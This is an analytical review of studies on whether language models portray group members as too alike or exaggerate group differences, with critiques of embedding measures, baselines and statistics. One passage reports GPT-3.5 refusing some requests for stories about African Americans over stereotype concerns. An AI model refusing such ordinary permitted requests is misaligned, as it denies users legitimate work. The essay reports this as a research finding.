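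The paper prints two stories about African American men that scored as the most similar of 124,750 pairs. Both begin "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and end with the man helping others to "embrace unity". In one, he shatters stereotypes with his compassionate heart, and in the other he defies them with his intelligence and compassion. Even the least similar pair had related themes, with one man feeling the weight of history on his shoulders and the other waking up in a world where color no longer mattered.

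Stories about White American men followed their own formula. The paper also prints 20 randomly chosen stories about them, and seven mention privilege, usually as something the hero regrets or overcomes. Lee and colleagues point out that writers seldom label a character as White, so a prompt that does so may lead the model to draw on an unusually narrow set of texts. They suggest that their study therefore understates the bias, since stories about an unlabelled "man" might vary more. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

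### Is it only the subject matter?

Minority characters might seem alike only because the model keeps giving them the same plot. Lee and colleagues used a topic model, a program that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. Hardship was the main topic in 42% of texts about African Americans and 4% of those about White Americans.

The researchers then told GPT-3.5 not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity. The share of texts about minorities that contained "adversity" or "barrier" fell from 25% to 3%. The gap in similarity roughly halved for African and Asian Americans but grew for Hispanic Americans. The researchers also asked for stories about a chef preparing a special meal for a loved one. None of the stories about minority chefs contained "adversity" or "barrier", yet they were still more alike than the stories about White chefs. The bias also appeared when the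 researchers compared only texts about hardship. A shared plot therefore explains at most part of the gap.

The last column of the table fits poorly with the claim that models portray minorities as living a narrower range of lives. The five most common topics covered 70% of the texts about White Americans, the highest share for any group, though Lee and colleagues had expected those texts to be spread over the most topics. They take this as further evidence that topics don't explain the bias. It also suggests that texts about minorities are more alike in wording or finer meaning, not in their range of subjects.

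GPT-3.5 refused only 50 of the 52,000 requests, but 35 of the refusals were for texts about African Americans and three were for texts about White Americans. One refusal cited a commitment to avoiding stereotypes and offered a story "focused on resilience and triumph instead". In this case, trying to avoid stereotypes led back to the most repetitive theme in the collection, as resilience was already the most characteristic word of both hardship topics.

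The main result held under six other ways of computing similarity, and also when the researchers deleted all words for race and gender. The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites a 2025 paper by Lee and Jeon that likewise found text about minorities to be more predictable, although other researchers dispute what such similarity scores measure. The 2024 study has no human baseline, so it shows that GPT-3.5 treated groups differently, but not how far any of its portrayals were from real people or from stories by human authors.

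Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias could arise because the training text contains fewer and less varied examples of minorities, or because it reflects the dominant group's stereotypes of them. They propose training two otherwise identical models, one on racially balanced text, to see whether the bias shrinks.

### Answering as a member of a group

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compare models with real people and argue that the way developers train models makes two errors likely.

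A model misportrays a group when it describes the group as outsiders see it. People rarely mention their ethnicity when they write online. If a Black woman posts about her holiday without mentioning that she is Black, the model can't learn from her post how Black women write about holidays. The phrase "a Black woman" appears mostly in text about Black women, and outsiders may have written at least as much of this text as Black women have. A model told to speak as a Black woman draws on all of it.

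The other error is flattening. In pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next word and receives a penalty:

loss = −ln(probability given to the word that actually came next)

Wang and colleagues argue that the training loss rewards likely answers and discourages a wide range of them. This argument is incomplete. Suppose that 60% of a group would answer yes to a question, 40% would answer no, and the training text reflects this. A model that gives "yes" a probability of *q* has an average loss of −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.6. The ideal model by this standard would therefore reproduce the disagreement. If real models don't, something else must be the cause, such as lopsided training text or post-training.

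To test for both errors, the researchers recruited 3,200 people online. For each of 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age or disability, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, all in free text. Some questions were about what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Others were about political issues such as healthcare and gun regulation, or were small tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) gave 100 answers to each question for each identity.

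The results on misportrayal do not divide by majority and minority status. For each identity, the researchers used six measures on the four models, making 24 comparisons of whether a model's answers were closer to outsiders' imitations or to members' own words. On the question about life in America, answers for "a White person" were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24. The figure was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. No other identity, including Black and Asian people, showed this result in most comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely remark on being White, so most text that mentions it comes from others.

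On political questions, the models' answers for women and members of Generation Z were consistently closer to the imitations, but their answers for White people were not. Speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said that it could not fully see images of the crowds at the border. The error did not appear on the small tasks, because neither people's nor models' answers depended much on identity.

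The models' answers varied less than people's on almost every measure, for almost every identity and all four models. The researchers measured variety by the share of unusual words and phrases, by two statistics on the spread of the answers' embeddings, and by how many points of a five-point scale the answers covered. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points. The scale comparison is a little unfair, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models', but the other measures don't have this problem.

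Models speaking as non-binary people often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns. The real participants were less uniform. One used both "he" and "they", and another discussed who counts as non-binary.

This is strong evidence that these models flattened people, but they flattened men, White people and people without disabilities too. Wang and colleagues argue that the same flattening does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, though they do not claim that minorities came out worse on their measures. Flattening can also hide differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women.

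### Names, randomness and star signs

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the prompts by replacing "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, since writers' names appear alongside their text more often than their race does. This often brought answers closer to what Black men and women had written about themselves, except when Llama 2 answered as a Black man. It helped less for White men and women. The method doesn't work for identities that names don't reveal, such as impaired vision.

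Another option was to raise the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. At 1.4, up from the default of 1, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense. Its answers then contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's did, but the added randomness did not supply the missing opinions, and the answers still fell short on the other three measures.

Some designers use identity prompts only to get a wider spread of ideas, not to represent anyone. For this purpose, the researchers compared demographic labels with political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs and short invented biographies, such as one of a person with a cat named George. All four models could reach their widest spread without a demographic label. The invented biographies did best on three of the models, and star signs and personality types did well on the fourth.

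Demographic labels also had a drawback. When GPT-4 replied to a friend's post as a Black woman, it opened with phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while as a White man it opened with "Hey buddy". Such answers may also exaggerate differences between groups.

### Simulated voters

Opinion surveys allow a more exact comparison, because they record how many members of a group hold each view. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, used the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US voters. They divided its 6,475 respondents by sex, race, education and religion into 395 groups, such as Hispanic Catholic men with graduate degrees. They then had GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer as a member of each group. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option instead of collecting many answers.

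The researchers counted a group as nearly unanimous if more than 95% of its members chose the same answer. The percentages of nearly unanimous groups were as follows.

| Source | Abortion | Unauthorized immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | Not stated, but lower |

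So on abortion, the doubling occurred in only two of the four models. Li and colleagues reply that the 95% threshold is arbitrary and that the full distributions show less variation in every model than in the survey.

The figures for real people probably overstate how much they agree. The groups average about 16 respondents, but many are much smaller, and a group of one always counts as unanimous. On abortion, two answers drawn from the same group matched 70% of the time when every group counted equally, but only 44% when larger groups counted for more. The real gap between people and the most uniform models is therefore probably wider than 40% against 80%.

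Li and colleagues explain the uniformity by what they call accuracy optimisation. Suppose again that 60% of a group says yes, and that a model says yes with probability *q*. The chance that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is

match rate = 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

The match rate rises with *q*, the model's probability of answering yes, until *q* = 1. A model that copies the group's 60–40 split matches 52% of the time, and one that always says yes matches 60%. A developer who rewards correct guesses about individuals will therefore get a model that erases the minority opinion, even if its training text represented everyone fairly. The paper's title refers to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection.

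Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to next-word prediction, but the pre-training penalty favours copying the split in answers, as shown above. Their explanation fits post-training better, where a model may be rewarded for giving the one answer that most raters prefer. The results only partly support it. The smallest model was the least accurate and the least uniform, as the theory predicts, but Llama 70B was slightly more accurate than Llama 405B on abortion and much less uniform. Always giving a group's most common answer would have achieved a match rate of 77%, whereas GPT-4 achieved 55% because it often settled on a less common answer.

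The amount of detail in the prompt also changed the result. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, GPT-4 mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, which half the real respondents chose. When the prompt also gave race, education and religion, GPT-4 mostly answered that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. GPT-4's answers for all the subgroups of women therefore did not add up to its answers for women as a whole, as they must in a real survey.

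Li and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. To simulate men, a researcher can ask the model to speak as each of many specific kinds of men, then combine the answers in proportion to each group's numbers. This gives more variety than asking for "a man", but the variety comes from differences between the subgroups, and answers within each subgroup may still be too alike.

The survey answers show reduced variation in all groups, as does Wang and colleagues' free text. Li and colleagues do not report whether Black or Hispanic groups lost more variation than White ones.

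### Newer models

All the models in these three studies are well behind current ones, and none is a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. Wang and colleagues predicted that the limitations would last as long as developers kept training models on online text in the same way.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the general flattening has persisted. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, with real ones. The simulated answers varied less on every question, and their standard deviation was on average only 24% of the real one. Their spread was closest to the real one on homosexuality, which the paper describes as the one moral issue on which the models seemed to reflect the division in Singapore.

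*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) also found that simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. After further training on an earlier round of the same survey, the model could identify which questions divide people most, but it still underestimated how much people disagree. The simulations were good at predicting which questions would get higher average answers, and usually good at predicting which would separate groups. But in one case, the model predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for much less time than White respondents, when Black respondents actually kept theirs open for slightly longer.

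Less is known about whether newer models portray members of minorities as more alike than members of other groups. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of simulated participants, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that accuracy and variance are both lower for historically disadvantaged groups. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) audited 12 models and found worse average bias scores for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series than for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This is a reason not to assume that newer models are fairer, but the scores do not measure how alike the models portray a group's members to be.

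A model's role-play may also show less disagreement within a group than the model describes when asked about the group directly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models described the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulated it. For example, a model might correctly estimate that a group is split 60–40 on a question, yet give the majority's answer nearly every time it speaks as a member.

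## The case that the evidence for homogenisation is weak

Much of the evidence that models portray members of a group as too alike comes from other models. For example, a researcher has one model write about Black and White Americans, uses a second model to turn the texts into embeddings, and compares the similarity scores. Sceptics object that the second model may be biased too, that many studies have no baseline for how alike the texts ought to be, and that uniform text doesn't prove that any culture has lost anything. Most of them argue only that the published measurements can't establish homogenisation, not that it isn't happening.

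### A second model does the measuring

Two of the three researchers who reported that GPT-3.5 portrayed minorities as more alike than White Americans later questioned their own method. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, point out that the embedding models used to measure similarity also learn from text full of stereotypes. An embedding model might therefore score any two texts about Black Americans as similar regardless of content, and researchers would wrongly attribute that bias to the model that wrote the texts.

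Lee and Lai therefore did not use embeddings. They gave GPT-4 sentences such as "An American person named Tanisha is playing a sport" and asked it to name the sport in a single word or phrase. They used 18 such situations, including commuting, preparing food and reading a book. They used first names to indicate the person's race and gender, with 15 names for each of eight groups. GPT-4 answered 50 times per name, for a total of 6,000 answers per situation.

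Answers this short can simply be counted. Lee and Lai calculated the probability of differentiation, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

P = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Each *p* is the share of answers that name a particular thing. If 80% of the answers for a group were "basketball" and 20% were "tennis", P would be 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. With an even split, P would be 0.5. Some of the results follow.

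| Situation | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a sport | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Preparing food | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Commuting | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Using a phone app | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Answers for White names were less varied than those for a given minority in 8 to 10 of the 18 situations, and more varied in 8 to 10. Across all 18, answers for White names did not differ significantly in variety from those for any of the minorities.

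Lee and Lai then repeated the study with small changes, counting a result as replicated if its original size fell within the new 95% confidence interval. They had expected about 60 of the 72 comparisons (54 between races and 18 between men and women) to replicate. Only one did when they switched to GPT-3.5, one when they replaced the names with group labels, and seven when they changed the word "person" in the prompt to "individual". They conclude that the bias is brittle, and that the bias in earlier studies may have come from the embedding models.

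The brittleness is less certain than it appears from these counts. Lee and Lai estimated uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the names. Each group had only 15 names, but their intervals for the effect sizes are about as narrow as if the resamples were 1,000 independent observations. With intervals that narrow, even an exact repeat of the study could often fail their test.

They also published intervals for the probabilities themselves, which are much wider. These overlap or touch in 49 of the 54 racial comparisons, and in three of the five exceptions the answers for White names were less varied. That looks more like no clear racial bias than like a strong bias that keeps changing direction.

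Naming a sport is also a narrow test of a model's speech. One-word answers can't reveal similarities in wording or finer meaning, which are the kinds of similarity GPT-3.5's stories seemed to have. Lee and Lai accept that the bias may be stronger in longer texts. Their study makes the embedding explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is right.

Embeddings have also done poorly in a direct comparison with human judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity. Embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.61. For form, or how the answers were written, the correlation was only 0.14, which was not significant.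 One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but raters gave its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

This shows that embeddings are imprecise, but not that they are biased against minorities. The raters' judgements of form also depended largely on length and lists, so the study doesn't show how well embeddings detect differences in dialect or politeness.

### More models, same instrument

The bias does appear in newer models when researchers again use embeddings to measure it. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that texts about Black Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans in five of six models. These five results are weaker evidence against the charge of brittleness than they seem. They are not independent confirmations, because a bias in the embedding model would affect the scores whichever language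 model wrote the texts. Lee and Jeon recognised this problem with embeddings in an earlier version, *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Token Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (2025), and recommended developing methods that avoid it.

They also looked for a cause inside the models, in the probabilities from which a model draws each next token (a word or part of a word). If a model were more certain of what comes next when writing about Black Americans, its texts about them would tend to repeat themselves. One measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

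entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

A model that gives two words an equal chance has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the first word 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33.

Lee and Jeon found greater certainty when GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 wrote about Black Americans, but little such difference in the other models. Most of the models that showed the bias when measured with embeddings therefore lacked its proposed cause. In those cases, the embedding model could have created the bias. But passages can also be similar as a whole, since two stories can share a plot even if each word was hard to predict.

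### Many pairs from few texts

Lee and Jeon's results for each model rest on 79,600 pairs of texts, but those pairs came from only 800 texts, 200 for each of four groups. Each group's 200 texts form 19,900 pairs, and each text appears in 199 of them. A single odd story therefore lowers 199 scores, so treating the pairs as independent makes the standard error too small, as it did for the Indian and American writers' texts.

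To see by how much, suppose that the similarity of two texts depends partly on how typical each text is of its group and partly on the particular pairing. If σ_a² is the variance due to each text and σ_e² the variance due to the pairing, the average similarity among *n* texts has a variance of

4σ_a²/*n* + 2σ_e²/(*n*(*n* − 1))

The first term shrinks with the number of texts, and only the second shrinks with the number of pairs. If the texts account for half the variation in scores and *n* is 200, the true standard error is 0.071 standard deviations. Treating the pairs as independent gives 0.0071, which is ten times too small. With two sets of 200 texts for each race, a racial gap of 0.1 standard deviations would then seem to be 14 standard errors from zero, and so almost certainly real. The gap is actually 1.4 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance.

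This correction would not overturn the original GPT-3.5 result. Lee and colleagues had 52,000 texts, and on the same assumptions their gap of 0.33 between African and White Americans would still be more than 25 standard errors from zero. But the texts came from only 13 formats, and more texts in those formats can't show what the model would do in others. If the bias depends on the prompt, as Lee and Lai believe, the number of prompts matters more than the number of texts. The effect may also be small where it is real. In Lee and Jeon's data, race explained less than 4% of the variation in similarity.

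### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

The broader claim, that models write too uniformly whoever the subject is, has a different weakness. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real chatbot queries with no single right answer. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these, 50 times each, and focused on 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

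As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues scored random pairs from the whole collection, which all fell between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any competent writer's answers to the same prompt would score higher than that, since they share a topic. A fairer comparison is between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

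Jiang and colleagues gave them the answers from 43 models, so they could make this comparison on the original data. To separate the ideas, they used a program to group the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings. For 15 prompts, they had the language model Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
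| Different ideas, as labelled by Claude | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test with min-p, a way of choosing words that is supposed to increase variety. The figures were at least as high under ordinary settings.

A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers express the same idea. But pairs from the same prompt exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the stricter baseline explains only part of the similarity. Even that part may be overstated, because Schaeffer and colleagues built the baseline from models' answers, which may share a style that raises similarity scores even when the ideas differ. Human answers with different ideas might score lower, which would leave more of the similarity unexplained.

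Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of these and a weaver in 13.6%. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%, compared with 90.2% in the answers from the original 43 models. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied, since one dominant metaphor is less varied than two equally common ones. Time was an unusually favourable example for the claim of homogenisation, though, because it was among the topics with the least varied answers, out of the 12 they tried.

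Whether 80.5% is too high depends on what people would write. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it almost as often. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot on three prompts, but set the results aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

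The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. It describes the two clusters as visible regions of a two-dimensional plot and states that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

### What better prompts can do

Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling left most of the similarity in place, and argued that developers should change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one method is little evidence about others. They tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they asked the model to avoid clichés, and in another, they told it to write as a poet known for startling imagery.

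All five rewordings increased variety on most measures. With the poet prompt, the pooled answers varied along an effective 120 dimensions, up from 44. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea on each topic fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify.

However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not significant. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good. Prompting can make a model give its most common answer less often, but these results don't show that the model produces more ideas.

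Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not resolve whether the Artificial Hivemind is real", and that a comparison with human answers could strengthen or weaken the case.

The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of models over three yearly releases, from 2024 to 2026. The families' answers moved 10% closer together when measured by embeddings, but 9.6% further apart when measured by sentence matching. Individual models did become more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

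The criticism about baselines doesn't apply to some of the evidence for homogenisation. The surveys that compare simulated voters with real ones have a human baseline and don't need embeddings. The experiment with Indian and American writers included people who wrote without AI. Studies of homogeneity bias compare minorities with White Americans under the same prompts, so similarity caused by the shared prompt should affect both groups. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* describes a study that gave people and models the same creativity tasks, such as finding new uses for common objects, and found the models' answers significantly more alike.

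### Chatbots against a web search

Some studies use baselines other than human answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compares models before and after post-training to isolate how that stage affects the range of climate solutions they mention. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wikipedia's lists of people in various professions, and reports that all the tested models together named only 2 to 24% of the people on each list. Most people, however, could also name only a small fraction of the entries.

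In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models with a Google search. They asked about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and important figures and events from 12 countries, using 200 wordings for each. A model broke the answers into 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims that implied each other, so two wordings of the same fact counted once.

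To measure variety, the researchers borrowed a formula from ecology, where it serves to count species:

diversity = exp(−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …))

This is the exponential of the entropy, where each *p* is now the share of a distinct claim. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and three others make up 10% each, the diversity is 2.6, because the rare claims add little.

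The search results, up to 40 web pages per topic, averaged 3,110, while the most diverse model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. Search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and the true gap is probably larger because the sample of web pages captured less of the available variety. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5's answers as at least 18.7% less varied than Google's, but on the paper's averages they were 15.7% less varied.

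In the same study, diversity rose over successive releases in every model family except Qwen, and models produced more varied claims when they could draw on retrieved web pages. The comparison between models and web pages also somewhat favours the web pages, since dozens of authors wrote them, whereas each model was a single source. One human expert who answered 200 questions on a topic would probably repeat a lot too.

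Wright and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia is more relevant to culture. They matched the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English version significantly more for five countries, and the local version more for none. But the researchers asked their questions in English, so someone who asked in the local language might get different answers.

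This evidence concerns the facts that models present, not how anyone speaks. A chatbot could give a Brazilian user a narrow account of Brazilian history without affecting that person's Portuguese.

### From output to culture

Hakka is a Chinese language spoken by a minority in Taiwan, where Mandarin dominates. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) describes how AI might weaken it. Speakers may switch to Mandarin to get things done if chatbots work badly in Hakka. If chatbots instead write fluent but standardised Hakka, local vocabulary and forms of politeness may disappear from what people read. Either process could reduce the amount of varied, human-written Hakka available to train later models.

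Chang stresses that this is a hypothesis. He reviews several of the studies that critics rely on, including those on Western-leaning writing suggestions and on rewriting, and concludes that they offer plausible mechanisms but no direct proof that minority languages are declining. None of them studied Hakka. Languages decline when parents stop passing them on, or when schools, workplaces and media use another language, and a chatbot is at most one influence among these. It could also help, for example by making it easier for learners to write in Hakka.

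Evidence of decline would have to come from what people do. Chang proposes testing whether people who are able and willing to use a minority language switch away from it more often when AI performs poorly in it, after accounting for their proficiency and the task. He cautions that switching isn't always a loss, because many multilingual people mix languages by choice. More Hakka text wouldn't prove that the language was healthy either, since machines might have written it.

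### A test that would meet the objections

An adequate test of flattening would begin with human writing. Researchers could recruit a few hundred members of a minority and of the majority, and have them complete several dozen everyday writing tasks under supervision and without AI. Supervision matters because of what happened to Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot. A model would then do the same tasks in the role of each participant.

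The researchers would need more than one measure of similarity. They could count dialect markers and distinct ideas, and ask members of each group to judge how alike the texts are without knowing which ones people wrote. They should use embeddings only if the embedding scores agree with those judgements, and agree equally well for both groups. Otherwise Lee and Lai's objection would still apply.

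For each group, the result would be a ratio:

retained variation = variance among the model's texts / variance among the human texts

Suppose the human texts have a variance of 5 in the majority and 4 in the minority, and the model's texts have variances of 2 and 1.6. The model's minority texts are more alike than its majority texts, but it has kept 40% of the variation in both groups, so it shows flattening without homogeneity bias. If the variance of the model's minority texts were 0.8, it would have kept only 20% of that group's variation, and it would show homogeneity bias. Researchers also need to compare the difference between the group averages in the model's texts with the difference in human texts, to tell whether the model erases or exaggerates it.

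The researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole writers and whole tasks, never pairs of texts. They should also publish the prompts in advance and include small rewordings, so that readers can see whether a result depends on using "person" rather than "individual".

Testing for cultural change requires a longer experiment. In Taiwan, for example, researchers could randomly assign schools with Hakka-speaking pupils to an assistant that works well in Hakka, one that works badly in it, or none. They would assign whole schools because pupils pick up language from each other. After a year or more, they would record how often pupils chose Hakka over Mandarin, and how varied their Hakka was when they spoke and wrote without the assistant. The group with no assistant would be the hardest to maintain, since its pupils could still use a chatbot at home.

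## The case that models exaggerate group differences

Some researchers argue that models exaggerate differences between groups rather than flatten them. They say models treat identity as deciding what people think, so simulated members of different groups disagree far more than real ones do. A company that tests an idea on simulated customers might then find a divide between groups that doesn't exist.

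Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, make this case using two large surveys. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, about topics such as abortion, gun permits and trust in other people, with answers from 14,704 Americans between 2016 and 2024. They also took 16 questions from the World Values Survey, with answers from 91,774 people in 63 countries. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama) then answered each question in the role of roughly 100 real respondents. For Americans, the prompt gave the respondent's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. One version of the prompt asked for a single answer, and another for the probability of each option.

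The researchers also fitted simple predictors to half of the real respondents and tested them on people from the other half. One was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. It got 59% of the American answers right. The best language model only matched it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table got about 39% of the answers right, and the language models got 17 to 28%.

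The models did much better on totals. When the prompt asked for probabilities, they came close to the overall split of American opinion. A researcher who checked only the totals would not notice that the models had attributed many of the opinions to the wrong people.

### The stereotyping index

Chen and colleagues measure exaggeration by how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

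share explained = between-group variance / total variance

stereotyping index = share explained in the model − share explained in real people

In the earlier example of formality scores, group membership explained one sixth of the variation, or 17%. If it explained 50% of the variation in a model's output, the index would be 0.33.

The most striking case is a question about confidence in the people who run banks. Among real Americans, the share who had "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven categories of political views. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers, an index of about 0.66. Another question asked whether it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman takes care of the home. Political views explained about 10% of the variation among real people and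 60 to 69% in the models.

A wider gap between liberals and conservatives can't fully explain the bank result. If the model's answers within each political category had varied as much as real people's, the gaps between categories would have had to be about 11.5 times as wide as the real ones to raise the share from 1.5% to 67%. The largest real gap was 11 percentage points, so it would have had to grow to more than 100 points, which is impossible. The model's answers within each category must therefore have been more alike than real people's.

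Most of the other results are much smaller. The median index for the American questions was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt. That median is based on only three questions, because the index requires answers that can be put in order. A second measure, covering all ten questions, also showed exaggeration. For Claude Sonnet, the exaggeration was significant in 22 of 40 comparisons.

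Chen and colleagues then asked what would happen if a company or campaign acted on the simulated answers. For Sonnet's single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. Sonnet put the wrong group highest in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of international ones. In 28% of international comparisons, Sonnet showed a gap of at least 25 points where real groups differed by 10 or less. On whether the government should provide for everyone, for example, people with different levels of education differed by under 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation.

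Stronger models did not do better. Claude Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Claude Haiku on both surveys with both prompts. The larger Llama also scored higher than the smaller one, except in one test where 85% of the smaller model's answers were unreadable. Part of this may be because weaker models answer somewhat at random, which adds variation within every group and lowers the share of variation that identity explains, even if their stereotypes are just as strong.

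### Race and country

The largest figures are for political groups rather than cultural or ethnic ones. Chen and colleagues pool results across several ways of grouping Americans and do not give a separate index for race.

For the international survey, they report significant exaggeration in nearly all of 32 comparisons for three of the four models. They describe these as comparisons by country, but with 16 questions only half of them can be. The country results also have a problem with sample size. The models played about 91 people per question, fewer than two for each of the 63 countries. In a sample that small, a grouping seems to explain a lot by luck. If *n* people fall into *k* groups that have nothing to do with their answers, the expected share is

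share explained by chance = (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

With 91 people in 63 countries, chance alone would explain 62/90, or 69%, of the variation. The researchers calculated the real share from the full survey, where the effect of chance is negligible, and they describe no correction for the model's share. Much of the apparent exaggeration by country could therefore be an artefact. Chance also widens the gaps between the highest and lowest groups when groups are small. With seven political categories and 99 people, chance would explain only about 6%, which can't account for the bank result but is as large as many of the smaller American indices.

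*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) used the same international survey but reported something closer to a flattening of group differences. Even when the prompt named another country, the models' answers stayed close to Western positions and varied much less than real people's answers.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) report separate figures for race in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. They had eight models simulate groups in 15 rounds of the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey. For each group and question, the model divided 1,000 imaginary members among the possible answers. They then calculated what percentage of a group would have to change their answers for the group to match the population as a whole. The averages for GPT-4o-mini were as follows.

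| Identity | Real groups | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Political party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |

GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the differences by gender and party but not those by race. It may still have misrepresented racial groups, since it could have moved their answers by the right amount in the wrong direction. Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. On one question about worries over jobs, 23% of Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answers to match the population, but GPT-4o-mini produced exactly the same answers for Hispanic people as for everyone else. On a question about paying bills, it made high earners 2.5 times as distinctive as they really are.

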